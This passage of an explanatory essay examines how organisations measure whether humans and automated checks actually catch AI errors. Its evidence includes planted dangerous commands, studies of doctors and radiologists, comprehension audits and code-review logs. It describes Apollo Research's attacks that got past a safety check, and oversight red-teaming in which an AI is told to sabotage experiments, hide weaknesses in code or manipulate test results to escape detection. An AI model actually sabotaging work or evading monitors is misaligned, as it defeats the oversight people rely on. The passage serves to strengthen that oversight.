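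Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic then ran the automated check on the same commands, and it blocked 937 (89%). The rest of this table follows from Anthropic's figures for where the testers and the check disagreed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
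| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers were more likely to miss commands that the check also missed, refusing 15% of those it blocked and only 5% of those it allowed. A weak reviewer can still be valuable if their misses are unrelated to the AI's. Had the misses been unrelated here, testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the check.

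Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout. The vendor would have missed the testers' decline if it had planted errors only at the start of sessions, so an organisation should plant them at random points in the working day.

Long sessions are also a concern in airport screening. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Zurich research centre CASRA, describes a study of false-threat data in which screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes during that time.

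With more than 1,000 testers, the 13.6% figure is precise to within about two percentage points for people in the same situation, but how well it applies to anyone else is much less certain. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them more careless than an engineer in charge of a live database. They also knew they were being watched, and the command was clearly dangerous, so they had some reason to do better than usual, and nobody knows which effect was stronger.

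The decline over a session is also less certain than the average. Anthropic did not say how many testers reached 50 requests, or whether the vendor chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. Testers who saw the command after 50 requests may have been working faster from the start.

The comparison with the automated check has further weaknesses. Anthropic built the check to block destructive commands, so a test made up of such commands suited it. Anthropic was also promoting the check as a product, and did not report how many harmless commands it blocked in the experiment. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of the 75-percentage-point difference.

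Planted errors can test automated reviewers too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work and shared some of those that got past Anthropic's check. Anthropic used them to strengthen the check. Apollo then tested it on a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, so any improvement couldn't have come from tuning the check to those particular attacks. In that set, the strengthened check caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. A company could likewise guard against its human reviewers becoming familiar with planted errors by holding some back for later tests.

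### Doctors with an AI's draft in front of them

Medical researchers have run smaller tests with professionals doing something close to their normal work. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before sending it but missed about two-thirds of the errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics reported that most of the doctors missed mistakes serious enough to endanger patients.

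An override rate could have hidden this, since a doctor can improve the wording of every draft and still leave the wrong advice in. But the study used only four errors, and another four might have given a very different result. More than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, and the research on rare targets suggests that doctors using a more accurate AI might miss an even larger share of errors because they would see them less often.

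Reviewers can do much better than this. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, cites a case in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were very common there, and reviewers had every reason to expect them. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be harder to notice than false statements. In Litvak's test, the only errors that every AI reviewer missed were omissions. A company should therefore plant omissions as well as wrong figures, because wrong figures are easy to create but may overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

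A missed error does not show whether the AI misled the reviewer or the case was hard. Dratsch and colleagues addressed this by comparing how the same radiologists performed when an AI's suggestions were right and when they were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right and 20% when they were wrong, while the most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. The AI was imaginary and its suggestions were wrong unusually often, so these percentages may not hold in a hospital, but the method would work with a real system.

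### Mystery shoppers and saboteurs

The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information when a reviewer disagrees with the AI, to make sure that the reviewer's input is meaningful. This test is optional, whereas the regulator expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. The guidance doesn't specify how many tests to run or what result would be acceptable.

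Chan and colleagues propose a harder test for AI companies, which they call oversight red-teaming. The company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert hidden weaknesses into code or manipulate test results, and measures the percentage of these attempts that its oversight catches. An AI system trying to avoid detection may produce errors much harder to spot than ordinary mistakes, so a company that plants only ordinary mistakes would overestimate its protection against sabotage.

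The test must run in a closed copy of the company's systems to prevent real damage, which makes it less realistic. Chan and colleagues rate it as fairly difficult to run. They add that it measures how well oversight can work, but doesn't show how much oversight a company does on an ordinary day. It also doesn't show whether an AI would attempt sabotage without instructions.

### Asking people to explain their own work

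In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a test that doesn't need planted errors. They worry that staff at AI companies are approving AI-written research they don't understand. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, study it and, at short notice, question the people responsible for it, much as examiners do at a thesis defence. Staff could use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions.

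For each important part of the work, at least one person would have to explain how it was designed, how the code behaves and why the team made its main decisions. Nobody would have to explain the inner workings of an AI model better than the field as a whole can. If the team failed, the company would have to halt any release that depended on the work until the auditors confirmed that the team understood it. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

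Bodkin and colleagues calculate that a 99% chance of finding at least one failure takes 17 random audits when a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 when only 5% would. That many audits are enough to raise an alarm, but estimating the failure rate accurately would take many more.

Comprehension audits could cover errors that nobody has thought to plant, because a person who understands the system has some chance of noticing a new kind of problem. But an engineer who can explain the payment code perfectly may still approve a change without reading it. Nobody has yet tried the audits. The proposed pilot would consist of 22 audits over three months and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit. Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the pilot found no gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were ineffective. They could make this easier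 to judge by auditing a few people who had not worked on the project and checking whether the auditors noticed.

Bodkin and colleagues used logs to show that reviewers' attention is declining. They analysed pull requests in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. By the later period, human comments per 1,000 lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed was more stable, at about 80% for those without signs of AI use. For 42 accounts that submit pull requests in bulk, the share fell from about half to less than 30%, or to about 40% counting only projects active throughout.

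Much of the drop in comments per line may come from the amount of code. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments, comments per line would have fallen to 35% of the earlier level. Reviewers may therefore have been working as hard as before but giving each line less attention because they had far more to read. The figures don't show whether more errors got past them. Bodkin and colleagues would use such figures to decide where to audit and rely on the audits to judge whether people understand the work.

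### Resentment and stray errors

Reviewers may resent being tested in secret, especially if the results affect their pay. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, which gives screeners a reason to memorise the test images or stop too many bags. An organisation can reduce the resentment by telling staff that it plants errors, but not when, and by not punishing people who miss them. Telling staff need not ruin the test, since the screeners whom Buser and colleagues studied knew about the false threats and their scores still predicted how they did in covert tests.

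Planting errors can also make people too relaxed about real problems. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only false threats may assume a suspicious bag is safe once they learn it contains no planted image. A code reviewer who finds a serious error might likewise assume it is another test and not ask how it got there. Telling reviewers immediately which errors were planted would help, as long as they treat every other error as real.

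The most serious objection is that a planted error could reach customers, a risk that grows as review weakens. If reviewers at the payments company catch 90% of 20 planted errors each month, they approve two. If the company then fails to remove one in every 100 of the planted errors they approve, one will reach customers about every four years, compared with nearly ten real errors that already do so each year. If the detection rate has fallen to 33%, reviewers will approve about 13 planted errors a month, and one will reach customers roughly every seven or eight months.

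The company can avoid most of this risk by showing reviewers an altered copy of the change instead of putting the error into the real code. Airports and Anthropic did something similar, since the false bomb and the dangerous command existed only on a screen. The company would also have to keep the altered copies away from its AI agents, which might otherwise build on them.

Even an accurate detection rate measures only the reviewers' performance. The team with 1,000 outputs a week also depends on later tests and repairs, which can absorb ten errors a week. It could check these safeguards by planting errors in work that has already passed review, in a copy of the system that customers can't reach. If the safeguards can now absorb only six errors a week while eight escape review, the safety margin is gone, even if the reviewers are doing no worse than last month.
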